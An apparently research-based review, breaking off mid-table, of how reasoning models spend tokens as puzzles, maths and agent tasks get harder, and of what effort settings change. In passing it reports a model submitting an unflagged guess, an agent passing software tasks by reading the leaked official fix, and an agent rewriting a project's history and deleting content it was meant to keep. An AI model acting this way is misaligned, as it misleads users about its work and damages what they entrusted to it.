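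Lawsen also asked models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of a list of moves. Several succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran only a few trials. The program is a textbook exercise, so writing it is poor evidence that a model can carry out the moves. Shojaee and colleagues had put the algorithm into the prompt and found that models still failed at about the same puzzle size as without it. A list of moves for 15 disks is about a thousand times as long as one for 5, but the program is the same length for both, so the number of tokens a puzzle needs depends on what the experimenter asks for.

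### When a bigger puzzle isn't harder

The other main objection concerned River Crossing. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the first version of the Apple paper included such puzzles and counted models as failing them. A model that gave up on them quickly was right to do so. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these puzzles as well, and pointed out that most of their models had already collapsed at three pairs, which needs only 11 moves. The objection therefore does not explain the failures on smaller puzzles.

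Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the River Crossing test using only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the most tokens and failed most often on puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With a boat for four, it reliably solved puzzles of up to 100 pairs without using many more tokens than on small ones. These larger puzzles are still easy because one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs.

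Gemini was therefore working hardest on the puzzles that were hardest for it, although a plot against the number of pairs would hide this.

As with River Crossing, the size of other puzzles often doesn't track their difficulty. *NOLLI* (2026), a collection of English and Korean puzzles, compared an obvious measure of puzzle size with how hard the puzzles had turned out to be. Size grew with difficulty in only 8 of 15 kinds of puzzle, and in two kinds the harder puzzles were shorter. Experimenters can make a puzzle harder without enlarging it, for instance by hiding information or adding constraints.

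### Newer models and more puzzles

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) used a much wider range of puzzles in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*. They tested four models on 21 grid puzzles, including Tents, at four levels of difficulty, with five puzzles of each kind per level. Average token use rose at every level:

| Model | Trivial | Human easy | Human normal | Human hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
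| GPT-5 | 4,154 | 10,180 | 17,274 | 19,862 |
| Qwen3 235B | 10,257 | 19,033 | 23,104 | 23,609 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7,695 | 20,633 | 27,038 | 36,787 |
| Kimi K2 | 10,602 | 29,714 | 43,751 | 61,307 |

Over the same levels, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 5.7%, and at the hardest level no other model solved more than 1%.

The results for individual puzzles don't contradict the peak reported in 2025, though the rising token averages seem to. From "Human normal" to "Human hard", GPT-5's token use fell in 10 of the 21 kinds of puzzle, by more than a third in nine of them. In Magnets, for example, GPT-5 used about 14,500 tokens on each normal puzzle and solved all five, but used about 3,400 on each hard one and solved none. The average still rose because token use went up sharply in the other 11 kinds, which include all six hard puzzles that GPT-5 solved. Qwen3's token use fell in 11 kinds, but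 never by more than 28%.

With five puzzles per cell, some of these drops are surely noise. Some may come from technical faults. In a separate analysis of failed Tents attempts, Berdoz and colleagues excluded runs that broke off before about 1,000 tokens. If the averages here include such runs, they are too low. But a drop as large as the one in Magnets, from five solved puzzles to none, looks a lot like what happened to o3-mini.

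To find out what the extra tokens were for, the researchers split the traces from 85 solved Tents puzzles into individual claims, such as "this cell can't hold a tent", and worked out which claims led to the solution. Longer traces contained more checking relative to the claims that led to the solution (correlation 0.53). Trace length was almost uncorrelated with how directly the reasoning led to the solution (−0.05). Part of the rise in tokens therefore seems to be extra checking.

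The way a puzzle is presented can affect whether models use more tokens as it gets harder. In *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026), the token use of eight models showed no consistent trend across five difficulty levels when they had to give the whole solution at once. When they solved the same kind of puzzle one step at a time, they used more than five times as many tokens, and the number rose more clearly with difficulty. Letting them backtrack roughly doubled token use, but it then rose less steeply with difficulty.

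Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, studied a task that remains feasible at every size. (This is Zhimin Hu, not the Hu who wrote the letter about performative scaffolding.) The model sees a table of trials, each listing the values of several variables, all 0 or 1, and an outcome. Two of the variables determine the outcome through a logical rule, and the model must find them. The researchers varied the number of variables from 3 to 16 and added up to five trials beyond the minimum the problem needs.

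R1's answers were nearly always correct, and the length of its output in characters grew roughly linearly with both the number of variables and the number of trials. Output length did not peak, but a peak would be unlikely on a task that was never too hard for R1, so the result supports only the rising half of the curve.

As with Arthur's items, some of the growth may reflect the amount of text, since the additional trials make the output longer without making the answer harder to find. But R1 also wrote more for XOR than for AND-like rules with the same number of variables. Table size can't explain this difference, so it is better evidence of effort scaling than the growth with size. Under AND, the outcome is 1 only if both variables are 1, so a trial with outcome 1 eliminates every variable that was 0. Under XOR, the outcome is 1 if the two variables differ, so such a trial doesn't eliminate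 any single variable.

The straight line is also interesting because the number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of variables, from 3 pairs with 3 variables to 120 with 16. R1 avoided most of that growth by changing its method. On small problems it tended to test one pair after another, and on larger ones it more often went through the trials and crossed off the pairs that each trial ruled out. Hu and colleagues had another language model classify the methods, and it agreed with human labels in 86% of a test sample. They interpret the switch as a sensible use of limited resources, but acknowledge that trace length might instead reflect how much a model can keep track of without writing it down.

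### What a fall in tokens can mean

Token use can fall because a model has found a shortcut that still gives the right answer, such as writing a program instead of listing moves. Accuracy usually distinguishes this from a failure. In the Apple experiments, accuracy collapsed as token use fell, so the models hadn't found a shortcut that worked. They may have tried one that didn't, such as guessing the rest of a pattern.

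A fall in token use can also come from how researchers count tokens. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues requested a few Hanoi moves at a time, a mistake ended the run, so an early mistake kept the total low however hard the model was working. They therefore measured tokens per request, which also rose and then fell. But when two copies of the model solved the puzzle in conversation, token use stayed high on towers that were too difficult, and the copies often moved disks back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule. The same model may therefore stop early or continue without making progress, depending on the setup.

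Alternatively, training may teach a model a usual maximum length. If long answers were penalized or rarely correct during training, the model may seldom exceed a certain number of tokens, however hard the puzzle. Token use should then level off instead of falling. Qwen3 235B's results roughly fit this pattern. On the hardest level, its averages for the 21 kinds of puzzle all lay between about 18,000 and 32,000 tokens, and its overall average was only 2% higher than on the level below. GPT-5's averages ranged from about 2,000 to 40,000, so a fixed maximum can't explain its short attempts.

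The remaining explanation is that the model gives up. The clearest examples come from mathematics. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Erik Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2026 on 113 problems, most of which no human had solved. They sorted the problems into four levels, from already solved to potential breakthroughs. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average token use fell at each level, from 26,800 to 19,900. GPT-5.4 Pro's rose from 34,900 to 51,200 and then fell to 26,900. By contrast, Kimi K2.6 used slightly more tokens on the hardest level than on the easiest.

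The three models with readable traces also switched approach more often per 1,000 tokens as the difficulty level rose, which suggests that they dropped each idea sooner. On one problem, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote "I'm going to fail. But I must output something" and submitted a guess. It hinted at time pressure in several traces, although it had no time limit.

The researchers assigned these levels by judgment, and the models mostly had one attempt per problem, so this is much weaker evidence than a series of puzzles provides. But it does show that a rise and fall can still occur in models from 2026.

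Giving up may be the right decision, since extra tokens are worth using only while they might still solve the problem. A model that scaled its effort perfectly would therefore also use more tokens as puzzles got harder and then fewer, so what matters is whether the drop comes at the right difficulty. Stopping early seems reasonable on a problem that no mathematician has solved, but it looks more like underthinking on a Tower of Hanoi with 9 disks, where the full solution takes about 5,000 tokens and the budget is 64,000. Han-yu Wang's proposed experiment with random token budgets could show whether it is underthinking.

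What a model does after it gives up also matters to the user. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its trace that its answer was a guess, but nothing in the code it submitted showed this.

Nobody seems to have published results for the strongest models of late 2026 on puzzles of steadily increasing size. Such a test would need much harder puzzles, and the Tower of Hanoi would be a poor choice because its solution soon becomes too long for any output limit. Puzzles whose answers are short but still hard to find, like the task with the two hidden variables, would avoid this problem, which spoiled part of the 2025 results.

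## Two-part questions and the amount of work in a task

The puzzle experiments show whether token use rises with difficulty, but they don't establish how much it should rise. In *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) propose that a model that divides its effort well uses tokens in proportion to the complexity of the question. They define complexity as the smallest number of elementary computing steps in a valid solution. Nobody can calculate that number for an ordinary maths question, so they test two simpler properties.

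Write C(x) for the average number of reasoning tokens a model uses on question x. Monotonicity means that effort never falls as complexity rises:

if complexity(x₁) ≤ complexity(x₂), then C(x₁) ≤ C(x₂)

Compositionality means that two independent questions in one prompt cost about as much as the two asked separately:

C(x₁ and x₂) ≈ C(x₁) + C(x₂)

Questions are independent if their complexities add up, so that solving one saves no work on the other.

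Together, the two properties imply that the number of tokens is proportional to complexity. If a question of complexity u takes f(u) tokens, then m independent questions of that kind have a combined complexity of m × u and, by compositionality, take m × f(u) tokens. By monotonicity, questions of equal complexity take equal numbers of tokens, so a single question three times as complex as another must take three times as many tokens.

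This standard is demanding and may not be the right one. A solution can be short but hard to find, and a good model would then use far more tokens than its length suggests. A model that correctly stops early on problems it cannot solve would also violate monotonicity.

### Longer versions of the same question

To test monotonicity, Zhang and colleagues wrote 40 questions, ten each in maths, science, language and code, and made 30 versions of each. Version N applies the same kind of operation N times. In one language question, the model moves through a grid of letters, and each move also shifts a row or column of the grid. They tested 11 models, mostly small ones with downloadable weights, and sampled eight answers to each version.

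They averaged token use over the 40 questions and calculated the rank correlation between these averages and N. The correlation was at least 0.967 for ten of the models and 0.875 for the other, R1-1.5B. This model is the smallest of four derived from DeepSeek-R1, and the number in its name is its size in billions of parameters, the model's adjustable numbers. Its correlation was only 0.15 on code and −0.35 on language, and it wrote no reasoning on some code questions.

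The high correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Averaging over 40 questions hides the questions where token use doesn't rise. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the rise, so Model A from the earlier table would get a perfect score. Finally, the test compares each question only with longer versions of itself, but monotonicity is supposed to hold between any two questions.

### Squaring 55

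The paper's opening example compares different questions, and there the order breaks down. These are its figures for DeepSeek-R1:

| Question | Reasoning tokens | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the sum of 1 through 10 | 525 | 75% |
| Square the number 55 | 1,197 | 38% |
| Compute the sum of 1 through 10, then square that sum | 817 | 50% |

The sum is 55, so the last question seems to include all the work of the second and more. Yet R1 used 380 fewer tokens on the last question than on the second (the paper rounds the gap to about 300). The token counts for the two parts add up to 1,722, more than twice what R1 used on the last question.

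This result is weak evidence. The accuracies look like multiples of one eighth, and if R1 made eight attempts at each question, 38% and 50% are only three and four right answers. They are also surprisingly low, since reasoning models, including R1, got nearly all the arithmetic right in the comparison with human response times. The combined question may also have been in R1's training data. Project Euler, a popular website of programming puzzles, gives the square of the sum of the first ten numbers, 3,025, in the text of its sixth problem.

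The example still got more attention than the main result. The Decoder based its headline, *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones*, on the example and wrongly reported that accuracy was lower on the combined question than on squaring alone. In the systematic test, nearly every model wrote more as the number of steps grew.

### Two questions in one prompt

For compositionality, Zhang and colleagues made 250 pairs from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. They paired questions from different subjects, such as algebra and geometry, so that the two would be roughly independent, and asked the model to answer them in order. They measured the departure from simple addition as

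deviation = Σ |C(x₁ and x₂) − C(x₁) − C(x₂)| / Σ (C(x₁) + C(x₂))

where the sums run over all the pairs. A deviation of 0 means that the costs always add up exactly.

Every model fell well short, with deviations ranging from 0.32 for Phi-4-mini to 0.53 for R1-1.5B. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the only closed model, had a deviation of 0.34, but this figure is less certain because its provider returns only a summary of the reasoning. Rewording the prompt made little difference.

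Some of this deviation is noise, because differences above and below the sum don't cancel in this formula. If token counts typically varied between runs by half their mean, even a perfectly additive model would have a deviation of about 0.14 with eight runs per question. Noise alone would scatter the pairs evenly above and below the sum, but most of them fell below it.

R1-1.5B did much worse on one pair of questions when they were asked together. The first question asks how many assortments of six cookies one can choose from three kinds, and the second asks for the remainder of a long polynomial. When the questions were asked separately, the model used 2,177 and 3,547 tokens and always got them right. When they were asked together, it used 732 tokens in total and its accuracy fell to 25%. In the paper's printed trace, the model answers the cookie question correctly, then adds up eleven small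 numbers without checking and gets −1 instead of −10.

### Training on answers whose lengths add up

Zhang and colleagues argue that models fail to divide their effort consistently because nothing in their training data teaches them to. Developers choose worked solutions by rule of thumb or let a model generate them, and they rarely set a rule for how much reasoning each problem should get.

To see whether different examples would help, the researchers took pairs of training questions and had a larger model answer each question separately and both together, eight times per prompt. This gives 512 ways to pick one answer to each of a pair's three prompts. Among the sets with three correct answers, they kept the one in which the length of the combined answer was closest to the sum of the other two lengths. They then trained four small models further on about 3,900 such examples and, for comparison,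 trained the same models on correct answers picked at random. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks, in per cent.

| Model | Before | Random correct answers | Answers with additive lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 47.6 | 49.3 | 52.4 |
| R1-7B | 61.5 | 63.5 | 64.7 |
| R1-8B | 54.5 | 57.5 | 59.5 |
| Phi-4-mini | 59.5 | 61.3 | 63.9 |

The deviation fell from 0.53 to 0.31 for R1-1.5B and from 0.42 to 0.33 for R1-8B, about the level of Phi-4-mini without the training. R1-1.5B also became more monotonic, with its overall correlation rising from 0.875 to 0.977, although the training did not target monotonicity.

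The comparison with random answers makes the gain in accuracy fairly convincing, but additivity may not have caused it. Models usually use fewer tokens on a combined prompt than on its parts separately, so picking the answers whose lengths come closest to adding up favours long answers to combined prompts and short answers to single ones. Training on those lengths may have helped the models even if the lengths within each pair didn't add up. The experiment also doesn't really test whether the original training data caused the problem, since further training could correct it either way.

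### Should the costs add up?

A model can fail this test without doing anything wrong. Suppose it spends F tokens on getting started and finishing, for instance on restating the prompt and deciding how to present the answer, and a further amount in proportion to the work:

C(x) = F + a × work(x)

Two questions in one prompt incur F only once, so

C(x₁ and x₂) = C(x₁) + C(x₂) − F

If F = 400 and each question takes 600 tokens of actual work, the model uses 1,000 tokens on each question when they are asked separately and 1,600 in total when they are asked together. The deviation is 0.20, even though the model does the same work in both cases.

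Zhang and colleagues allow for overhead in their formulas but treat it as negligible in practice. It probably isn't negligible, but it can't fully explain the deviations. To produce even the lowest deviation of 0.32, F would have to be nearly two thirds of the work an average question takes, which seems far too much for competition maths. A fixed overhead also can't explain the squaring example, because both prompts would include it.

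Sub-tasks can also share work, even when they have different subject labels. For example, one of the pairs combines a question about walking diagonally across a field with an equation containing a square root, and both require squaring numbers. This overlap probably saves few tokens, but sharing matters more when the questions are alike.

A third possibility is that the model overthinks questions it gets one at a time. Srivastava, Bidhan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Under Constraint*, put up to 15 questions from the same dataset into one prompt. R1's reasoning fell from 2,973 tokens per question to 689, while its average accuracy rose from 75.0% to 79.4%. Over a third of that rise came from a single dataset, on which accuracy rose from 71% to 97%. Seeing similar questions together may have helped the model find a common pattern. Even so, R1 didn't need most of the tokens it used on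 single questions.

Using fewer tokens lowers accuracy on harder questions. In *REST* (2025), Pan, Pei and colleagues also gave R1 several problems at once. Its accuracy stayed at 96.2% on the school word problems of GSM8K but fell from 81.7% to 52.5% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition.

Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, found a pattern that accounts for both results. They built prompts of 3 to 20 tasks, all of which the model had solved in three out of three attempts on their own, and measured how much reasoning each one received. With k tasks in the prompt,

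tokens per task ≈ (tokens when alone) × kᵐ

with a median m of −0.54, although m ranged from −0.88 to −0.04 between models and datasets. The cut was roughly the same proportion for short and long tasks. Short ones apparently had tokens to spare, while long ones dropped below what they needed and failed. Extending the formula to two tasks gives 2^−0.54 ≈ 0.69, so a pair would cost about 31% less than the sum of its parts. That is close to the lower deviations that Zhang and colleagues measured.

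Stronger models also lose accuracy when questions are combined. When Li and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 difficult science questions ten at a time, its accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points on the ones it had always solved alone. But when they grouped the questions by how well the model had still answered each one in combination with others, its output fell by 24% while its accuracy went from 89.5% to 89.2%.

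When a model uses fewer tokens on a two-part question than on the two parts asked separately, it may be underthinking the pair or overthinking the single questions. Token counts alone can't distinguish these, but accuracy can help. If a model solves two independent questions with probabilities p₁ and p₂, it should get both right with probability p₁ × p₂. Accuracy on the cookie pair should have stayed near 100% but was 25%, which suggests underthinking.

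### Tokens per unit of work

Combining questions avoids having to specify how much work each one takes, but for some tasks theory provides a minimum. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified mathematical model of a language model, in which only a limited amount of information can feed into each new token. It proves that deciding whether a string of n digits has more ones than zeros takes a number of reasoning tokens at least proportional to n, and it proves similar results for two other tasks. GPT-5.2's token use grew roughly linearly with input length on all three. The paper also describes a task, following a chain of pointers from one item to the next, in which the work depends on the length of the chain and not on the length of the input, so the amount of text is a poor general measure of work.

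In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026) have the experimenter declare a workload W for each task, based on the task's structure. W is the number of steps in the reference solution for GSM8K, the depth of the proof for the logic benchmark ProofWriter, and the number of elementary clues for ZebraLogic puzzles. Their main benchmark, CogniLoad, lists statements such as "the people wearing green socks put on a red hat" and then asks about one person. Its workload is the number of conditions to check plus the number of changes that apply to that person.

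If T is the number of tokens the model generates, including the final answer, its overhead on a task is T / W, the tokens per unit of work. Two numbers then summarise a model:

mean overhead = mean(T / W)

coupling = mean(T) / (mean(W) × mean(T / W))

Coupling is 1 if overhead is the same at every workload, above 1 if overhead tends to grow with workload, and below 1 if it tends to shrink. The four invented models below each average 3,000 tokens across two tasks.

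| Model | Tokens at W = 10 | Tokens at W = 50 | Mean overhead | Coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1,000 | 5,000 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Fixed cost of 1,500 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 140 | 0.71 |
| Steeper than proportional | 500 | 5,500 | 80 | 1.25 |
| Same length every time | 3,000 | 3,000 | 180 | 0.56 |

The model with a fixed overhead satisfies monotonicity but has a coupling below 1, so neither a low coupling nor a failure of compositionality proves a fault. In the last row, a model with no effort scaling still gets a coupling of 0.56. This floor depends on how widely the workloads vary, so a coupling is hard to interpret by itself.

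On CogniLoad, mean overhead ranged from 13.7 to 127 tokens per unit of work across 25 models, and coupling ranged from 0.24 to 0.60. MiMo-7B-RL averaged 2,045 tokens on right answers and 2,048 on wrong ones, so it probably hit a fixed limit nearly every time. Its coupling of 0.30 is therefore roughly what to expect from a model whose output doesn't grow with the task. Compared with that baseline, o3 at 0.60 and GPT-5 at 0.58 scaled their effort substantially, though less than proportionally. R1-1.5B, at 0.24, may even have written less on the larger tasks.

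Kaiser and colleagues argue that models giving up early on large tasks can't fully explain couplings below 1, because wrong answers were on average 23% longer than right ones, even excluding runs that hit the overall token limit. But this comparison pools easy and hard tasks, so it has the same weakness as the averages of failed attempts discussed earlier. The token limit also lowers some couplings, because it cuts off runs that would have continued. Gemini 2.5 Pro hit the limit in 23% of its runs.

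To see how well these measures carry over from one benchmark to another, the researchers ranked 14 models on each of the four benchmarks and correlated the rankings. A proof step and a clue aren't comparable units, so here they defined each task's workload as the fewest tokens any reference model used to solve it.

| Measure | Rank correlations between benchmarks | 95% intervals that include zero |
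|---|---|---|
| Mean overhead | 0.43 to 0.79 | 0 of 6 |
| Accuracy | 0.29 to 0.78 | 4 of 6 |
| Coupling | −0.35 to 0.81 | 5 of 6 |

The intervals describe the correlations between benchmarks. The couplings themselves are fairly precise within CogniLoad. GSM8K and ProofWriter were the only two benchmarks that clearly ranked the models similarly on coupling. With the declared workloads, CogniLoad's correlations were lower still, from −0.59 to 0.39.

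Wordiness therefore looks like a fairly general trait of a model, but we can't safely predict how a model's effort will scale on one benchmark from its coupling on another. With only 14 models, a moderate relationship could easily have gone unnoticed. Kaiser and colleagues don't expect coupling to transfer, because it depends on how workloads are spread within each benchmark. They recommend using it only to compare models on the same benchmark.

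## What the effort setting changes on individual tasks

Most people pick one effort setting and use it for both easy and hard tasks. Raising the setting usually raises average token use, but whether the higher setting is worth its price depends largely on how the model divides the extra tokens between easy and hard tasks.

The straight-line formula used earlier can separate the two. With e for the effort setting,

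log₂(tokens) = a(e) + b(e) × difficulty

Suppose a model at low effort uses 500 tokens on an easy task (difficulty 0) and 8,000 on a hard one (difficulty 4). If high effort raises only a, by 2, the tasks take 2,000 and 32,000 tokens, four times as many as before. If high effort raises only b, from 1 to 1.5, the hard task still rises to 32,000 tokens but the easy one stays at 500. Average effort rises steeply in both cases, so the average can't show whether a setting raises a or b.

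### What developers describe

OpenAI tells customers that its reasoning models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at every setting, but gives no figures. It recommends the xhigh setting, one below the maximum, only to customers whose own tests show a clear benefit.

According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude also decides for each request whether to reason at all, and may answer a simple factual question without a reasoning trace. The effort setting is "soft guidance" on how readily and how deeply it reasons. At low effort, Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks, and even the maximum setting doesn't guarantee a trace. Google Cloud likewise describes "dynamic thinking" as the default for Gemini 3 models.

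Some models no longer let the user switch reasoning off. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects the setting "none", and Moon (2026) reports in *The Price of Thinking* that Claude Fable 5 rejected a request to disable reasoning.

Effort scaling is harder to measure when a model can skip reasoning. A trace of zero tokens has no logarithm, so researchers have to analyse how often a model reasons separately from how long it reasons when it does. Anthropic notes that Claude tends to reason less per request as a conversation gets longer. An experimenter who put easy tasks after hard ones in a single conversation could mistake this decline for effort scaling.

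### The same tasks at every setting

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, from October 2026, compares several effort settings on the same tasks, because a user who gets a right answer at high effort can't tell whether low effort would have been enough. Economists call a purchase with this problem a credence good.

They tested three GPT-5.6 models (Sol, Terra and Luna), Claude Sonnet 5, and four models with downloadable weights (GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash). Two of the benchmarks need only one call to the model per attempt: AIME 2026, with 30 competition maths problems and ten attempts at each, and GPQA Diamond, with 198 graduate science questions and four attempts at each. In the other two, the model worked as an agent, using tools over many calls. Terminal-Bench has 89 command-line tasks, and the researchers took 44 software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro. They had the resources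 for only one run per agent task at each setting.

Higher effort usually raised a model's average score. On Terminal-Bench, Luna solved 49.4% of tasks at low effort and 70.8% at xhigh, and six of the eight models did better at their highest setting than at their lowest setting with reasoning enabled. But a model's average can rise even if it fails some tasks it solved with less effort. In the table, a task is gained if the model solved it only at the higher setting, and lost if only at the lower one.

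| Model | Benchmark | Change of setting | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | GPQA Diamond | low to medium | 21 (10.6%) | 5 (2.5%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Terminal-Bench | high to xhigh | 5 (5.6%) | 8 (9.0%) |
| Kimi K3 | Terminal-Bench | low to max | 6 (6.7%) | 10 (11.2%) |
| GLM-5.2 | DeepSWE | high to max | 18 (15.9%) | 8 (7.1%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSWE | high to xhigh | 7 (6.2%) | 12 (10.6%) |
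| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSWE | high to xhigh | 2 (1.8%) | 3 (2.7%) |

The percentages are shares of all tasks in the benchmark, and the Kimi K3 counts follow from its published solve rates. DeepSWE is a set of 113 long software tasks, and its creators released four runs per setting. Most of these rows are cases the researchers singled out, so they probably overstate how common net losses are.

### Losses and chance

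A model may solve a task at lower effort and fail it at higher effort even if the extra effort didn't make success less likely. Suppose it has a 50% chance of solving the task at either setting. With one run at each, it will solve the task only at lower effort 25% of the time and only at higher effort another 25%.

If the effort setting had no effect, a task whose result changed between settings would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. Sol had 8 losses and 5 gains on Terminal-Bench, which is no evidence of harm because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 58% of the time. Sonnet 5's 12 losses and 7 gains are no evidence of harm either, since a split at least that uneven would occur 36% of the time. Inkling's result is the only one clearly beyond chance. It is a net gain, and the probability of such a result by chance is about 1 in 400.

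On DeepSWE, the researchers used a stricter check, counting a task as lost only if the model solved it at least once at the lower setting and failed all four runs at the higher one. Every model still lost at least one task at every step up in effort. This doesn't rule out chance either. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each run will solve it at least once in four runs 59% of the time and fail all four 41% of the time, so it would lose that task in about 24% of comparisons between two identical settings.

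The paper reports that the losses occurred at rates comparable to chance, and calls them observed reversals rather than real decreases. Showing a real drop in the success rate on one task, say from 80% to 50%, would take roughly 40 runs at each setting. So the audit doesn't establish that higher effort harms any particular task, but it does show that someone who runs each task only once can't count on a higher setting to succeed everywhere a lower one did.

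### What extra effort costs on tasks already solved

To measure the marginal value of extra effort, the researchers picked out the tasks that a model solved at every setting. Extra effort can't turn those failures into successes, because there are none, so they treated any extra cost as overspending:

relative cost at setting e = mean cost at e / mean cost at low effort

None of the four models with results for both settings below stayed near 1 here, as a model would if it used extra effort only on hard tasks.

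| Model | Benchmark | Relative cost at xhigh |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Terminal-Bench | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Terminal-Bench | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | SWE-Bench Pro | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | SWE-Bench Pro | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSWE | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | DeepSWE | 5.2 |

The largest ratio in the study was 42. These differences are much too large to be noise. For comparison, Moon ran Claude Sonnet 5 on AIME 2026 with effort explicitly set to high and with the default setting, which was also high. The explicit setting cost 15% more per call, and the 95% interval excluded zero. The gap may come from an undocumented difference between the two settings or from the sample of only 30 problems, but it suggests that small cost differences between settings are unreliable.

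Agents cost more at higher effort partly because they make more calls. Sol's average on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 14.7 calls to 28.4. The model rereads the task history on each call, so the cost of input alone rose from $0.17 to $0.60 per task. Turning reasoning off can also increase calls and cost. On agent tasks that Luna always solved, it made 21.5 calls with reasoning off, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

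*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* concludes that effort acts more like a fixed multiplier than a budget the model can leave unspent, so a higher setting raises *a* in the formula above. Hu and Wang instead described the GPT-OSS models' effort setting as a ceiling, but their tasks were so easy for those models that token use barely changed.

A fixed multiplier leaves the slope b unchanged, so it is compatible with effort scaling. The cost comparison can't show whether b also rises, because it leaves out tasks a model sometimes fails.

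The evidence that models use more effort than they need is weaker for the maths and science questions. The researchers counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, so a problem that a model solved once in ten tries at low effort and ten times in ten at xhigh counts as "always solved". Sonnet 5's average on AIME rose from 72.3% to 97.3% between those settings, and some of that improvement was probably on such problems. The extra effort was worthwhile on those problems because it made the model's answers more reliable.

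### Different work, not just more of it

Higher effort can also change how an agent tackles a task. The original SWE-Bench Pro files include each project's later history, which contains the official repair. Sol read that repair on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh, while its solve rate rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, Sol solved 59.1% at both settings. Much of the original gain therefore seems to have come from reading the repair, though 44 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate benefit from longer reasoning.

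Agents also checked their work more at higher effort, but the extra checks did not always help. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest effort settings, the average number of checks rose from 6.6 to 12.3, but it rose only from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both. In one task about removing secrets from a software project, GLM-5.2 passed at lower effort. At maximum effort, it checked more but also rewrote the project's history, deleting a part it was supposed to preserve.

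### Letting the model choose

The researchers also asked the models to read each task and, before attempting it, choose the lowest effort setting that would solve it. The models' choices did not consistently beat random ones, even though token use during an attempt often tracks difficulty.

In an alternative the paper calls naïve laddering, the model starts at the lowest setting and tries again at the highest if an outside check finds the answer wrong. Laddering matched or beat the highest setting alone for every model on every benchmark, which was guaranteed because it succeeds whenever the run at either setting does.

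The savings are more informative. Laddering cut the median cost by 25.3% on AIME and 41.5% on GPQA, but on Terminal-Bench it cost more for four of the eight models. On DeepSWE the researchers could also compare it with two attempts at the same setting. For Sol, the figures were:

| First attempt, then retry if it fails | Success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| low, low | 59.6% | $1.69 |
| low, xhigh | 76.8% | $3.80 |
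| xhigh, xhigh | 79.9% | $6.04 |

Laddering therefore gets most of the benefit of two expensive attempts for less money. But it needs a reliable external check, which many users don't have. Without one, the decision to retry would depend on the model's self-monitoring.

### Longer traces and wrong answers

The suspicion that more reasoning can hurt accuracy dates from the first reasoning models. Ballon, Algaba and Ginis (2025), in *The Relationship Between Reasoning and Performance in Large Language Models*, gave 4,428 Olympiad-level maths problems to OpenAI's o1-mini and to o3-mini at medium and high effort. Answers with longer reasoning traces were less often correct. After adjusting for difficulty and branch of mathematics, accuracy fell by 3.16 percentage points per 1,000 reasoning tokens for o1-mini, 1.96 for o3-mini at medium effort and 0.81 for o3-mini at high effort.

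This does not show that length causes errors, because the long traces may come from harder problems, as with the failed attempts discussed earlier. The adjustment used only broad levels of difficulty, and problems within a level can still differ greatly in difficulty for a particular model. Ballon and colleagues suggest that models may reason longer on problems they can't solve, or that longer reasoning may create more chances for error.

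The comparison of settings favours the first explanation. High effort more than doubled o3-mini's token use, and accuracy rose by about 4 points, whereas it should have fallen if length itself caused errors. High effort also used more tokens on problems that medium effort had already solved, so this older model uses unnecessary tokens just as the newer ones do.

The smaller decline at high effort also doesn't mean that o3-mini reasoned better there. Doubling the length of every trace would by itself cut the decline from 1.96 to 0.98 points per 1,000 tokens, not far from the measured 0.81, because the same drop in accuracy would be spread over twice as many tokens.

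*Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026), a later paper from the same laboratory, stopped models partway through their reasoning and made them answer. More reasoning raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the same 500 general knowledge and reasoning questions, from 50.4% with no reasoning to 60.0% after at most 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.6% after 8,192. But the traces still running became less typical as the token count rose. On GPQA, only 18.7% of Qwen's traces lasted beyond 8,192 tokens, so comparing long traces with short ones mostly compares harder questions with easier ones.

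Carlon and colleagues also compared effort settings in GPT-OSS at the same token count. When low- or medium-effort runs finished, their answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than answers extracted from high-effort runs cut off at the same point. At a fixed stop of 512 tokens, most of lower effort's advantage came from its runs having already finished. High effort could still be more accurate when it had time to finish, so the better setting depends partly on the deadline.

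### Where extra effort buys little

Finishing doesn't seem to help much with web research either. For *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy*, FutureSearch, which sells AI research tools, gave models more than 150 tasks such as finding a dataset or checking a fact.

| Model | Score, low | Score, high | Cost per task, low | Cost per task, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
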